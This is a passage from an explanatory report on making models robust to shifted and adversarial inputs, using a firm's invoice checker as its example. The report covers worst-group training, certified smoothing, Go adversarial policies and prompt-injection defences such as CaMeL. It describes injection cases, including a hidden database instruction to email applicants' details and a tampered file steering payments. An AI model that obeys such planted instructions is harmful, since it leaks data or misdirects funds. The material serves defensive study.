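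The method also guarantees that if the average squared change to the bills is at most r, the expected loss is at most γ × r plus the penalized loss. For r = 3, the new rule's error is at most 3 + 2.7 = 5.7, while the worst case for the old rule is 6.4. When a bound like this comes from a sample, it needs a margin for sampling error.

For a neural network with a smooth loss, a large enough penalty on the attacker's changes leaves the inner search with a single maximum, which it can find reliably. But a large penalty also keeps the attacker's changes small. With a smaller penalty there may be many maxima, and Sinha and colleagues' guarantee that the search finds the highest one no longer applies.

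### Rare groups

Worst-group training minimizes the loss in whichever known group has the highest loss. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2020), Sagawa, Koh and colleagues train the model on a weighted sum of the group losses, raising the weights of groups with high losses.

If the firm trains on 100,000 past invoices, only 100 of them are type D. If their combined weight rises to one half, each counts as much as 999 other invoices. A large network can memorize 100 invoices. Its training loss on type D then falls almost to zero and the algorithm shifts weight to other types, even though the checker may still misjudge 40% of new type D invoices.

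Sagawa and colleagues found this problem in a test on photographs of celebrities, where networks had to recognise blond hair and few of the blond people were men. Ordinary and worst-group training both fitted the training pictures almost perfectly, but both classified only about 41% of new pictures of blond men correctly. Adding a strong penalty on large weights, which prevented the network from memorising the pictures, did not help ordinary training. With worst-group training, it raised accuracy on blond men to about 87% and lowered average accuracy by about one percentage point.

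Scarce data also make the result hard to check. If the firm keeps 20 of its type D invoices for testing and the checker gets them all right, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. With ten new type D invoices a month, collecting another 1,000 would take more than eight years. Staff could write some themselves, but the checker would learn only from frauds they had thought of.

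### Certification by randomized smoothing

A certificate provides the upper bound that a search cannot. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, obtain one for any classifier by adding random noise to its input:

1. Make copies of the input and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy.
2. Run the classifier on a small batch of copies and take its most common answer.
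3. Run it on a larger batch to estimate how often it gives that answer, and calculate a lower confidence bound p on the probability.
4. If p is ½ or less, abstain. Otherwise, return the answer with a certified radius of

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The smoothed classifier, which returns the most probable answer under noise, gives the same answer for any input less than R away. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.326, so R is about 1.16.

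Moving the input by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. At worst, this lowers the answer's probability from p to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

In the example, a move of 0.5 can lower the top answer's probability from 99% to about 91%, and a move of 1.16 can lower it to 50%, where another answer might overtake it. This argument doesn't depend on how the classifier works, so the certificate holds even against an attacker who knows everything about the classifier. However, the classifier has to give consistent answers on noisy inputs, so developers usually train it with noise too.

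The number of noisy copies limits the certified radius. At σ = 0.5 and 99.9% confidence, the radius is about 1.23 if the classifier gives the same answer for all of 1,000 copies, and only about 1.9 if it does so for all of 100,000. More noise allows a larger radius but also hides details that the classifier needs.

Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in brightness, which runs from 0 to 1. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Changing each by 8 of 255 levels moves the image by 1.74, which is outside the certified radius of 1.16. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the same radius is too small to cover a change of one level in every value.

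The certificate also doesn't show that an answer is correct. If the checker wrongly pays a fraudulent invoice, the certificate may only guarantee that it pays similar ones too. Like any defense that covers only small changes, it doesn't protect against an invoice written from scratch. The correct answer can also change within the radius. In a coarse grey-scale scan, a decimal point may be a single black pixel, and erasing it moves the image by 1. A certificate whose radius includes that change would require the checker to give the same answer for $10.00 and $1000.

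### Changes of a different kind

Training against one kind of change may give little protection against others. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, tested ten classifiers from a public leaderboard for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. The leaderboard ranks classifiers by their accuracy when an attacker can change every colour value by up to 8 levels, and these ten scored between 43% and 71%. Compared with those scores, their accuracy was 12.3 percentage points lower when averaged over several kinds of change and 23.5 points lower under the worst kind for each model.

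The classifiers did worst when the limit applied to the total change instead of the change to each value. The leaderboard's limit allows a total change of about 96 across 3,072 values, but no single value can change by more than 0.03. Talluri's limits on the total were between 1 and 10, but 10 is enough to switch ten values completely from dark to bright, which the classifiers had not trained for.

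The size of the drop depends on how large a change of each kind the tester allows, and ten models on one data set are a small sample. But Talluri also cites a larger benchmark, *MultiRobustBench* (2023), which tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths. Their worst-case accuracy was below that of random guessing.

### Go programs and retrained attackers

An attacker can also succeed using only allowed inputs, as experiments with the board game Go showed. KataGo, an open-source program, plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) describes an attacker that won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo, although amateurs could beat the attacker. The attacker lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then captured the ring, a trick that people easily learn to defend against.

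*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first came from KataGo's developers, who had already added positions from the attack to its training. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which an attacker and KataGo took turns training against each other. For the third, they built a new program around a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board more directly than KataGo's network could. They then trained attackers against each defended program.

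| Defence | Original attacker's wins | Retrained attacker's wins | Attacker's computing power as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on positions from the attack | 0% | 92% | 8% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent | 90% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% | 78% | Not given |

Most of the successful attacks again used a ring of stones, varying its size or the stones inside it in ways that hardly matter to a human player. In a new kind of attack, KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then could not recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. This attack won 91% of games against a version of KataGo from December 2023.

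The defences did make attacks harder, especially when the program examined more positions before each move. The attacker's 90% win rate against the program trained over nine rounds fell to 42% when that program examined 65,536 positions per move. An attacker that used less compute won 81% of games at 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096. The attack based on the gift of two stones also became less effective when KataGo searched more.

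Learning to resist a known attack took little computing power, but finding new attacks to train on took much more. Over the nine rounds, the attackers used 18 times as much as the defender. Each round also trained the defender against only one attacker, and an attacker that had found one winning trick was under little pressure to find others.

These programs are now old. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined the two types of network and reduced the original attack's probability of success from 70% to 24%. But they tested positions from 24 existing games and did not train a new attacker against their network. Tseng and colleagues showed that neither playing strength nor a transformer alone makes a program robust, so it is unclear how well today's Go programs would withstand a retrained attacker.

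### Searching for failures with a generator

More encouraging results come from tasks where a program can generate new training examples. In *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, Nugent and Deng (2026) wrote generators that turn between 13 and 69 settings, such as the lighting or a person's pose, into an image and its correct label. The shift set contains every combination of settings. They designed the generators so that every image contains enough information to determine its label, since otherwise the worst case would be an unsolvable image.

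Their training algorithm, Simple-PAT, runs 16 searches alongside the model's training. Each search samples settings around a central point and moves towards those that produce the images the model handles worst. A training batch contains 224 images from these searches and 32 random ones, so the model still trains on ordinary cases. Every 40 steps, the algorithm restarts the least useful quarter of the searches, those that find low errors or lie close to another search.

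The four tasks were estimating the angle of a surface at each pixel, marking the pixels that belong to a chair in a simple room, doing the same in a cluttered room, and locating a person's joints. Nugent and Deng tested each model with six kinds of search, using a million images for each, and with the worst images found for every other model on the same task.

| Task | Worst error, ordinary training | Worst error, Simple-PAT | Median error, ordinary training | Median error, Simple-PAT |
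|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface angles | 43.4° | 27° | 0.89° | 1.7° |
| Chair, simple room | 4.78 | 2.16 | 0.0000055 | 0.000019 |
| Chair, cluttered room | 2.50 | 0.87 | 0.000019 | 0.000056 |
| Joint positions | 742 mm | 389 mm | 16 mm | 27 mm |

For the chairs, the error is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, so a value of 4.78 corresponds to a typical probability below 1%. Overall, Simple-PAT reduced the worst error by a factor of 2.1 compared with ordinary training. The median error roughly doubled or tripled but stayed small. For joint positions, accepting 11 mm more error in a typical case seems reasonable in exchange for 353 mm less in the worst one.

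Reweighting random images helped much less. Training only on the worst 13 images in each random batch of 256, which corresponds to a density-ratio bound of about 20, reduced the worst joint error only from 742 to 691 mm. Failures were too rare for random batches to contain many of them, whereas Simple-PAT could keep generating images close to each failure it found.

Random testing was also a misleading measure of the trained models' worst-case error. On surface angles, the worst error for ordinary training was 8.2° across a million random images, while the best search found an error of 43.4° with the same number of images. In the cluttered room, Simple-PAT had a higher worst error than ordinary training on random images (0.064 against 0.028), but its worst error under the strongest attack was about a third of ordinary training's.

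Simple-PAT's results varied between training runs. On surface angles, one of the first five runs ended with a worst error of 44.3°, no better than ordinary training. In a repeat with 15 runs, the average improvement was statistically significant, but two runs still had worst errors above 40°. Other runs had an average error of only 15.7° on the images behind these failures. A developer should therefore attack the specific model that will be deployed, because one run can fail badly even when the average over runs is good.

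### Does the protection carry over to new attacks?

Nugent and Deng found that Simple-PAT gave some protection against searches it did not use in training. As the attacks became stronger, the worst error grew less than half as fast as under ordinary training. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) reports similar evidence for a language model trained against an attacker that was also learning. The trained model was then tested against other attack methods. When another language model repeatedly rewrote the harmful request, the success rate fell from 45.0% before training to 7.2% afterwards. The success rate of a method that uses the model's gradients to find an effective string of text fell from 61.6% to 25.3%. The improvement against this second method may have been smaller because the training focused on readable prompts.

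The choice of search method can make protection look much better than it is. In the simple room, Simple-PAT trained with a search method called CMA-ES. A stronger version of CMA-ES found a worst error of 4.52 after ordinary training and 0.072 after Simple-PAT, a 63-fold reduction. Another method, TuRBO, found worst errors of 4.44 and 1.71, only a 2.6-fold reduction. A developer who tested the model only with the kind of search used in training would have missed most of the remaining error.

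Worst-case training seems to carry over best when it can search a set thoroughly and the difficulty changes smoothly across that set. In an early version of the simple room, small changes to an object's position or size also changed its colour unpredictably, and Simple-PAT did no better than one of the reweighting methods. Go has far more possible games than nine rounds of training could explore. Talluri's attacks on the image classifiers went outside the set the classifiers had trained on, so more training inside that set would not necessarily have helped.

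The evidence therefore supports using worst-case training to make failures rarer and harder to find. The training does not show that an intervention is valid unless the inner search is exact, as with the four invoice types, or a separate certificate is available. A generator with settings for prices, layouts and wording could give the firm many more type D invoices, but it would not produce a prompt injection in an attachment unless somebody had included that option.

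The firm also has to compare training with simpler measures. If two rounds reduce the error on type D from 40% to 15%, a supplier who sends 90 fraudulent type D invoices for $1,000 each would still collect about $13,500, compared with $36,000 before. Having a clerk review every type D invoice would prevent the whole loss for about $500. Training is more useful for types B and C, which make up 2,990 of the firm's 10,000 monthly invoices and would cost almost $15,000 a month to review.

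## Limiting what a fooled model can do, and randomising checks

Training and abstention aim to make the checker fail less often. Another approach is to assume an attacker will fool it and to limit the resulting harm. This is especially useful against prompt injection, which works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart.

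In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. A design that achieves this does not need to recognise attacks, so the theorems on the limits of filters do not rule it out.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

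CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, applies this principle to general-purpose agents. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced it, and *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains how it works. Suppose an employee asks the firm's agent to pay the invoice in the latest email from its paper supplier.

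1. A privileged model sees the employee's request but not the email. It writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python: fetch the email, find the amount and the account number, make the payment.
2. An interpreter runs the program. When a step involves reading the email, the interpreter calls a quarantined model, which has no tools and returns a value in a set format, such as a number. The privileged model never sees this value, so nothing in the email can change the plan.
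3. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels, so the account number is marked as coming from the email.
4. Before each action, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. For payments, the policy might require an account number from the firm's own records. If the number comes from the email, the interpreter refuses the payment or asks a person to approve it.

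Willison proposed the split between two models in 2023, but the split alone does not stop an attacker from changing the data that the plan uses. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes cannot add a step to the plan, but can replace Bob's address with their own. The labels and policies are meant to catch such changes.

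In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) estimate how much the fixed plan and the policies each contribute. They examined 144 task-attack pairs from the banking section of AgentDojo. In 97 of them, the attack needs an action that the task's plan would not contain, so fixing the plan in advance is normally enough to stop it. In the other 47, the plan may already contain the action the attacker needs, and security depends on the policies.

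### What the design guarantees

If the interpreter works correctly, CaMeL guarantees that the agent takes only actions that its program allows and that violate no policy. This guarantee holds for any injected text, including new kinds of attack. Untrusted data can still determine which of the program's existing branches runs. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*.

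The guarantee does not cover whether the agent's text is true. A hostile document can introduce false statements into a summary, and a reader may act on them. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, give the example of a PDF with an instruction to forward the file to an outside address. If the agent repeats the instruction in its summary, an employee may follow it. They also point out that CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, even though an attacker may have persuaded the user to paste it in.

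The policies can be wrong too. If the payment policy accepts any account number, the interpreter will enforce it and pay the attacker. A large organisation may have hundreds of tools, and someone has to write a policy for each and keep the policies consistent.

When a policy refers every doubtful case to a person, the requests can become constant, and Willison warns that people then start to say yes automatically. Tallam and Miller suggest matching the check to the risk. Reading public data would need no approval, moving a file a quick confirmation, and a bank transfer several forms of authentication. That seems sensible, but it depends on someone having put each action in the right category.

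### Results on AgentDojo and later tests

Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Two attacks still counted as successful. According to Garby and colleagues, in one, the user asked the agent to make a payment by following instructions in a document that the attacker had changed. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark's text matching counted this as a successful attack.

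Later tests have mostly confirmed CaMeL's security but found that it completes far fewer tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) used adapted versions of the released software, and *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) used newly generated attacks.

| Test of CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw*, all of AgentDojo | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 (30%) |
| Garby and colleagues, banking tasks with policy checks | None in the completed runs | 18 of 48 (37.5%) |
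| *The Devil is in the Context*, new attacks | 2.5% (17.5% with no defence) | 27.5% |

*SecureClaw* presents a rival system, which completed 59 of the 97 tasks, so its developers had an interest in the comparison. But Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *AutoDojo* after testing ten defences against attacks that a language model kept revising. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but on four of the five models it also reduced completion of ordinary tasks more than any other.

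One of the two main reasons for the lost tasks seems to be that strict policies forbid actions the tasks require. In the banking tests, CaMeL completed about twice as many tasks when Garby and colleagues turned off its policy checks, but some attacks then succeeded. One task told the agent to read a file and follow the file's instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program that could carry out whichever instruction it found, which defeated the purpose of fixing the plan in advance.

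The other reason is that the privileged model has to write its program before it sees any data. If an email refers to a second document, an ordinary agent can open that document, but CaMeL can do so only if the program already includes a step for it. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this effect with no policies in place, on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks where agents delegate work to other agents. Success fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Better models may recover part of this loss, but they cannot complete a task that the policy forbids.

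CaMeL also costs more to run. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent for the median AgentDojo task.

Garby and colleagues built an alternative called Randori, in which a program can explicitly mark an untrusted value as acceptable. It completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL without policy checks, and attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to follow payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file. Removing the option to accept untrusted values stopped the attack but also made honest tasks of the same kind impossible. No label can resolve this, because the user has asked the agent to obey a document that the attacker controls.

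Ma and colleagues found that such open-ended requests are much more dangerous in general. With no defence, standard attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action to outside content, and less than 64% of the time otherwise. The filter PIGuard stopped all of these attacks, but against revised attacks it failed 54.2% of the time on open-ended requests and 17.3% of the time on requests that specified everything. The revised attacks no longer had to look like instructions, and could be as simple as an ordinary-looking entry in a to-do list.

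### Where the separation can fail

CaMeL's guarantee depends on the interpreter's labels being right, and Garby and colleagues show how they can be wrong. Suppose a program sets a variable called "rich" to true, changes it to false if an account balance is low, and sends an email if it is still true. When the balance is high, the program skips the change. The interpreter labels only the assignments it runs, so it treats "rich" as public even though its value reveals that the balance is high. An injected instruction could not add this code to the plan, but the privileged model might write something similar by accident.

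The guarantee may also fail when one agent calls another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. A database contained a hidden instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address. The agents that fetched and summarised the data kept to their plans. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from a trusted user and added sending the email to its plan.

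Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents separately, so that the receiving agent's planner sees only the instructions. They tested the fix on five models, with 949 attacked tasks per model. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0% with the new protocol. The 0% result is weaker evidence for the protocol than the argument that untrusted text cannot reach a planner, because the attacks were a fixed set and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them even without protection.

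Agents that operate a graphical interface have a further weakness, since they must judge what is on the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted the design to such agents and tried several ways of double-checking what the agents saw. An advertisement disguised as a cookie notice got past one check, and an attack that altered pixels got past even the strictest.

### Simpler designs

Many agents do not need CaMeL's flexibility. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns for agents with narrower tasks and list what an attacker can still do under each.

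| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Influence the choice, if it is in the request |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its actions before reading untrusted text | Change the content of an action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer | Cause a wrong answer about that document |
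| Dual LLM | One model plans, and another reads untrusted text and stores the results out of the planner's sight | Corrupt the stored results |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Corrupt values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the steps before the deletion |

One of their examples is an agent that finds this month's invoices among a set of files and emails them to the accounts department. If one model reads everything, instructions in a malicious file could make it send other files to the attacker. With map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and answers only yes or no to whether it is an invoice. An attacker can then still get a malicious file sent to the accounts department, but could also have done that by writing a real invoice.

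The restriction on answers has to be tight. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that, for agents that write software, untrusted documentation be turned into a formal description with names of at most 30 characters. Willison (2025), in a blog post of the same title, wonders whether that is safe, since an attacker could choose a name like "run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance", which alludes to a command that deletes files.

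### Removing tools and approving actions

Designers can also cut off an agent's access to dangerous tools as soon as it reads something untrusted. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) uses computer-checked proofs to establish when this prevents leaks of private data. He compares the agent with an imaginary one that follows the same plan under the same controls but never obeys injected instructions. The real agent is secure if, whenever an attacker can use it to tell two possible secrets apart, some input to the imaginary agent would also tell them apart.

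Dongol proves that an agent with a fixed plan meets this standard if, when it first reads untrusted text, it permanently loses every tool an injection could call. The theorem assumes that each injection makes a single call, on a schedule that does not depend on the secrets. The timing of the removal matters because an agent that can still send messages after reading a malicious email and then a private file can send the file.

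This measure is unsuitable when the agent must read an email and then reply. A person could approve the reply instead, but Dongol shows that if the approval lets the agent send any one message, an injected instruction can use it to send private data. The system then blocks the real reply because the approval has been used up. Approving the exact message prevents this, although an attacker who can time the messages may still learn whether the private data matched the approved text.

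Dongol's proofs cover leaks, not unwanted payments, but payment approvals have the same weakness. A manager at the invoice firm should approve an exact amount and account, because permission to make "one payment" would let the agent pay anyone.

### A guardrail based on logic

In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose checking each action with formal logic. Their threat model treats the language model itself as the adversary, so it covers a hostile model as well as one that an attacker has fooled. The agent cannot act directly and must submit each action as a structured record, which ordinary code translates into a logical formula. A solver then checks whether the action is consistent with the current state of the system and a set of safety rules. If it is not, the system blocks the action.

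This can stop an attacker who splits a large transfer into small ones, because the state includes earlier actions. Suppose a supplier may receive at most $5,000 a month and has already received $4,500. A request for another $900 would bring the total to $5,400, which exceeds the limit. A rule that checked each payment separately would allow it.

The proof is by induction. The system starts in a safe state, a blocked action leaves the state as it was, and a permitted action leads to a safe state, so every state the system can reach is safe. The proof assumes that the record describes everything the action does, and that the agent can neither bypass the check nor change the rules.

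The translation also has to specify every fact that a rule depends on. The solver only looks for a consistent interpretation, so if the formulas don't specify whether an account is on the approved list, the solver could treat the account as approved and permit the payment.

In a test with money transfers, no attack succeeded, the system blocked no legitimate transfer, and the logical check took 0.44 milliseconds on average. Wu and colleagues call their experiments illustrative. The results show that the check is fast enough to use, but they give little evidence of how hard it would be to write complete rules for a real company.

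### Paying only confirmed accounts

The invoice firm can get much of this protection from its payment service's list of approved accounts. Before an account goes on the list, a clerk would confirm it by phone, using the number in the supplier's signed contract and never one printed on an invoice. A misjudged invoice then could not cause a payment to an unapproved account, even if it were type E and the model followed every instruction hidden in it.

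For example, an impostor gets nothing by sending type D invoices that carry real suppliers' names and the impostor's own account number, even when the checker accepts them. But the firm now depends on its clerks and its suppliers' staff not to confirm a false account.

The rule does not stop a confirmed supplier from billing for goods it never delivered. The checker can still pay the wrong amount, pay an invoice twice or reject an honest one. A dishonest supplier can still collect up to the monthly limit of $5,000.

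### Randomised checks

Checking whether the goods arrived would reduce that loss, but the firm cannot afford to check every delivery, and suppliers will eventually work out any fixed rule for choosing which ones to check. The firm can choose deliveries at random so that suppliers cannot predict which ones it will check.

Game theorists study this problem with security games, in which a defender has too few guards to cover every target. Suppose one guard protects two gates, and an attacker gains 10 by getting through the first or 5 by getting through the second. If the guard always stands at the first gate, the attacker uses the second and gains 5. If the guard always stands at the second, the attacker uses the first and gains 10.

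Now suppose the guard stands at the first gate with probability q, chosen afresh each day. The attacker knows q but not where the guard will be today, and can expect to gain

10 × (1 − q) at the first gate, or 5 × q at the second

The attacker picks the gate with the larger expected gain, so the defender does best by making the two gains equal. This gives q = 2/3 and an expected gain of 3.33 at either gate. The defender can announce the policy without weakening it, because the guarantee already assumes the attacker knows it.

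The daily choice has to stay secret. If the attacker can see where the guard is standing before choosing a gate, they gain 5 on two days out of three and 10 on the third, an average of 6.67, which is worse for the defender than always guarding the first gate. Even with secrecy, 3.33 is only the average gain, and a lucky attacker can still gain 10, so randomising is not enough if a single loss of 10 would ruin the defender.

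The invoice firm can use the same method to choose which deliveries to check. Suppose 2,000 of its 10,000 monthly invoices are for $1,000 and the other 8,000 for $375, and it can make 1,000 checks a month, each of which reliably detects fraud. If it checks a random 10% of all invoices, a fraudster who bills $1,000 expects to collect $900. If it checks a random half of the $1,000 invoices and none of the others, the fraudster expects to collect $500 from a large invoice and $375 from a small one. The second policy is better, even though it never checks 80% of the invoices.

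The firm needs fewer checks if being caught is expensive, as with the deposit considered earlier. If a supplier caught cheating loses L, fraud on an invoice for v does not pay on average when the probability of a check is at least

v / (v + L)

If L is $9,000, the firm has to check 10% of the $1,000 invoices and 4% of the $375 ones. That is 200 + 320 = 520 checks a month, which cost $2,600 at $5 each. But these rates do not deter a supplier that is about to go bankrupt and has nothing to lose, so the firm still relies on the monthly limit there.

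Security services have used such games. *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita and colleagues, 2008) describes ARMOR, a program that Los Angeles International Airport began using in 2007 to schedule checkpoints on its access roads and dog patrols in its terminals. ARMOR solves a larger version of the game above, with several possible types of attacker. Attacks on airports are too rare to show whether ARMOR deters anyone.

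An experiment with drink-driving checks in Rajasthan, India, gives better evidence that unpredictability works. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2019), in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, compared police stations that kept their checkpoint in the best location with stations that moved it among three locations. Moving the checkpoint reduced night-time accidents by 17% and deaths by 25%, while fixed checkpoints had no significant effect. The police did not use a game-theoretic model to set their schedule, so the experiment supports varying the location but does not show how much the exact probability of choosing each location matters.

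## Testing an intervention and keeping it valid

The invoice firm now has a retrained checker, clerks for doubtful invoices, a payment service with fixed limits, and random checks on deliveries. It can prove that the monthly limit caps what a supplier collects, but the proof covers only the design, and the software may have bugs. It has no proof of the checker's error rate on invoices that an attacker has tuned. The firm therefore has to test both the payment software and the checker.

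### Judging a claim of validity

The firm should first write down the property and the shift set, including what would count as a failure. Otherwise people may disagree later about whether a failure has occurred. In June 2026, shortly after Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5, a hacker claimed to have got past the model's safeguards with a prompt. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak.

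The testers should then get the full design, including the code, the payment rules and the checker's cut-off score, but not secrets that the firm draws anew each time, such as which deliveries it will check tomorrow.

Testers also need many rounds, and they need to see the result of each attempt before making the next. The firm should keep raising their budget until more effort stops producing better attacks. Suppose the firm will tolerate at most 6% of fraudulent invoices getting through, and testers get 1% through after 10 hours of work, 3% after 100 hours and 5% after 1,000. The checker is still within the limit, but each tenfold increase in effort has added two percentage points, so 10,000 hours would probably bring the rate to 7%. AI agents now find attacks automatically, which makes each round cheaper for both testers and attackers, so a budget that was large enough last year may be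 too small today.

Automated search does not replace people. In the retests of twelve published defences, people succeeded in several cases where the search had failed.

The firm also has to run ordinary invoices through the same version of the system that the testers attacked, because a checker could stop every fraudulent payment by rejecting all invoices, which would make it useless.

### Signs of false robustness

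A low attack success rate can also come from a faulty test. Several signs should make a reader suspicious:

- More freedom does not help the attacker. Someone who may change an input in any way should nearly always fool a fallible classifier. If the success rate stays low, the search is probably broken.
- Attackers who know the design do worse than attackers who don't. They could have ignored the extra knowledge, so they must be using a poor method.
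- The attack also fails when the safeguard is switched off.
- The judge resembles the safeguard. Researchers often use a language model to decide whether an output is harmful. Rando and colleagues point out that a defence could use the same model to filter its outputs and would then get a perfect score, however much harm both of them missed.
- The judge does not do its job. Some judges count every answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. Others refuse to judge. In a public test described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the automated grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% for one question.
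- Testers do not know which system they are testing. Developers often update models without announcing it. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to a weaker model.

### What a clean result can show

If a system fails with probability p on each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. For n = 3,000, this chance is 5% when p is about 0.1%. So after 3,000 random trials without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.1%. For other large values of n, this upper limit is about 3/n.

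The limit applies only to the distribution the trials were drawn from. Type D makes up 0.1% of past invoices, so a checker that misjudged every type D invoice and nothing else would have a failure rate of exactly 0.1%. If it misjudged 40% of them, it would still have about a 30% chance of making no errors on 3,000 random invoices. Testing 3,000 type D invoices would give a useful limit for that type, but the firm receives only about ten of them a month.

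The formula also doesn't apply to 3,000 failed attempts by people who learn as they go, because those attempts are neither random nor independent. The firm can instead treat each team of testers as one trial. If 20 teams each spend 100 hours and none succeeds, then with 95% confidence at most 14% of similar teams would succeed in 100 hours. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 teams, and real attackers may be more skilled or more patient than any of them.

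*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a small test to forecast failures over a much larger number of queries. An input may trigger a failure only once in a million tries, too rarely for ordinary sampling to detect, but researchers can sometimes calculate that chance from the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs. In the study, the highest chance among the inputs tested grew predictably with the number of inputs, and the forecasts worked for up to about 1,000 times as many queries as in the test.

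In a simplified version of the method, each tenfold increase in the number of inputs multiplies the logarithm of the highest failure probability among them by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 inputs triggers a failure once in a million tries, and the worst of 1,000 does so once in 10,000. The base-10 logarithm goes from −6 to −4, so the factor is two thirds. After three more steps the logarithm is about −1.2, so the worst of a million inputs would trigger the failure about 6.5% of the time. This estimate helps a developer who expects a million ordinary users, but an attacker who searches for bad inputs can reach the worst ones much sooner.

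### Estimating the worst case from existing data

The firm can also use old test data to estimate how badly a finished checker would do after a shift. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, provide a method for this. The user chooses some variables F whose distribution stays fixed and some variables M whose distribution may change. The data then have the distribution

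P(F) × P(M | F) × P(everything else | M, F)

and only the middle factor shifts. For a chosen ρ, the method looks for the worst-judged 1/ρ of the data in which F has the same distribution as before.

Suppose foreign suppliers send 10% of the firm's invoices, and that 1% of these are type D, 49% type C and 50% type B. Domestic suppliers send only types A and B. When any type can become ten times as common, the worst-case error is 1.63%, as before. But that worst mix is half types C and D, so foreign suppliers would have to send at least half of all invoices. If their share stays at 10%, their own invoices can become 10% type D and 90% type C, with an error rate of 5.8%, and domestic invoices can all become type B, with an error rate of 0.5%. The worst case is then

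0.10 × 5.8% + 0.90 × 0.5% = 1.03%

With many variables, the firm would have to predict the expected loss for each combination from limited data. Subbaswamy and colleagues correct for errors in these predictions. If m is the predicted loss on a case, ℓ the actual loss, and η a cut-off that depends on F, their estimate is the average over all cases of

η + ρ × max(m − η, 0) + ρ × h × (ℓ − m)

where h is 1 if m is above the cut-off and 0 otherwise. The first two terms are the formula from Duchi and colleagues, with a separate cut-off for each value of F. The last term is the correction. If ρ is 10 and the selected tenth of cases has a predicted loss of 3% but an actual loss of 4%, it adds the missing percentage point. The predictions for each case come from models fitted to other parts of the data, so they cannot simply reproduce that case's own loss.

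In an experiment with a medical diagnostic model, the choice of F affected the ages of the worst-case group. When all the model's inputs could shift, that group had a very different age distribution from the original patients, but when only doctors' decisions to order a test could shift, the age distribution stayed the same.

The method cannot assess events that are absent from the data. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of using emergency department records to predict performance in intensive care. The invoice firm's data still lacks type E. Rare events are also a problem. With 10,000 invoices and ρ = 1,000, the estimate would depend on the worst ten.

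### Prediction ranges that allow for a shift

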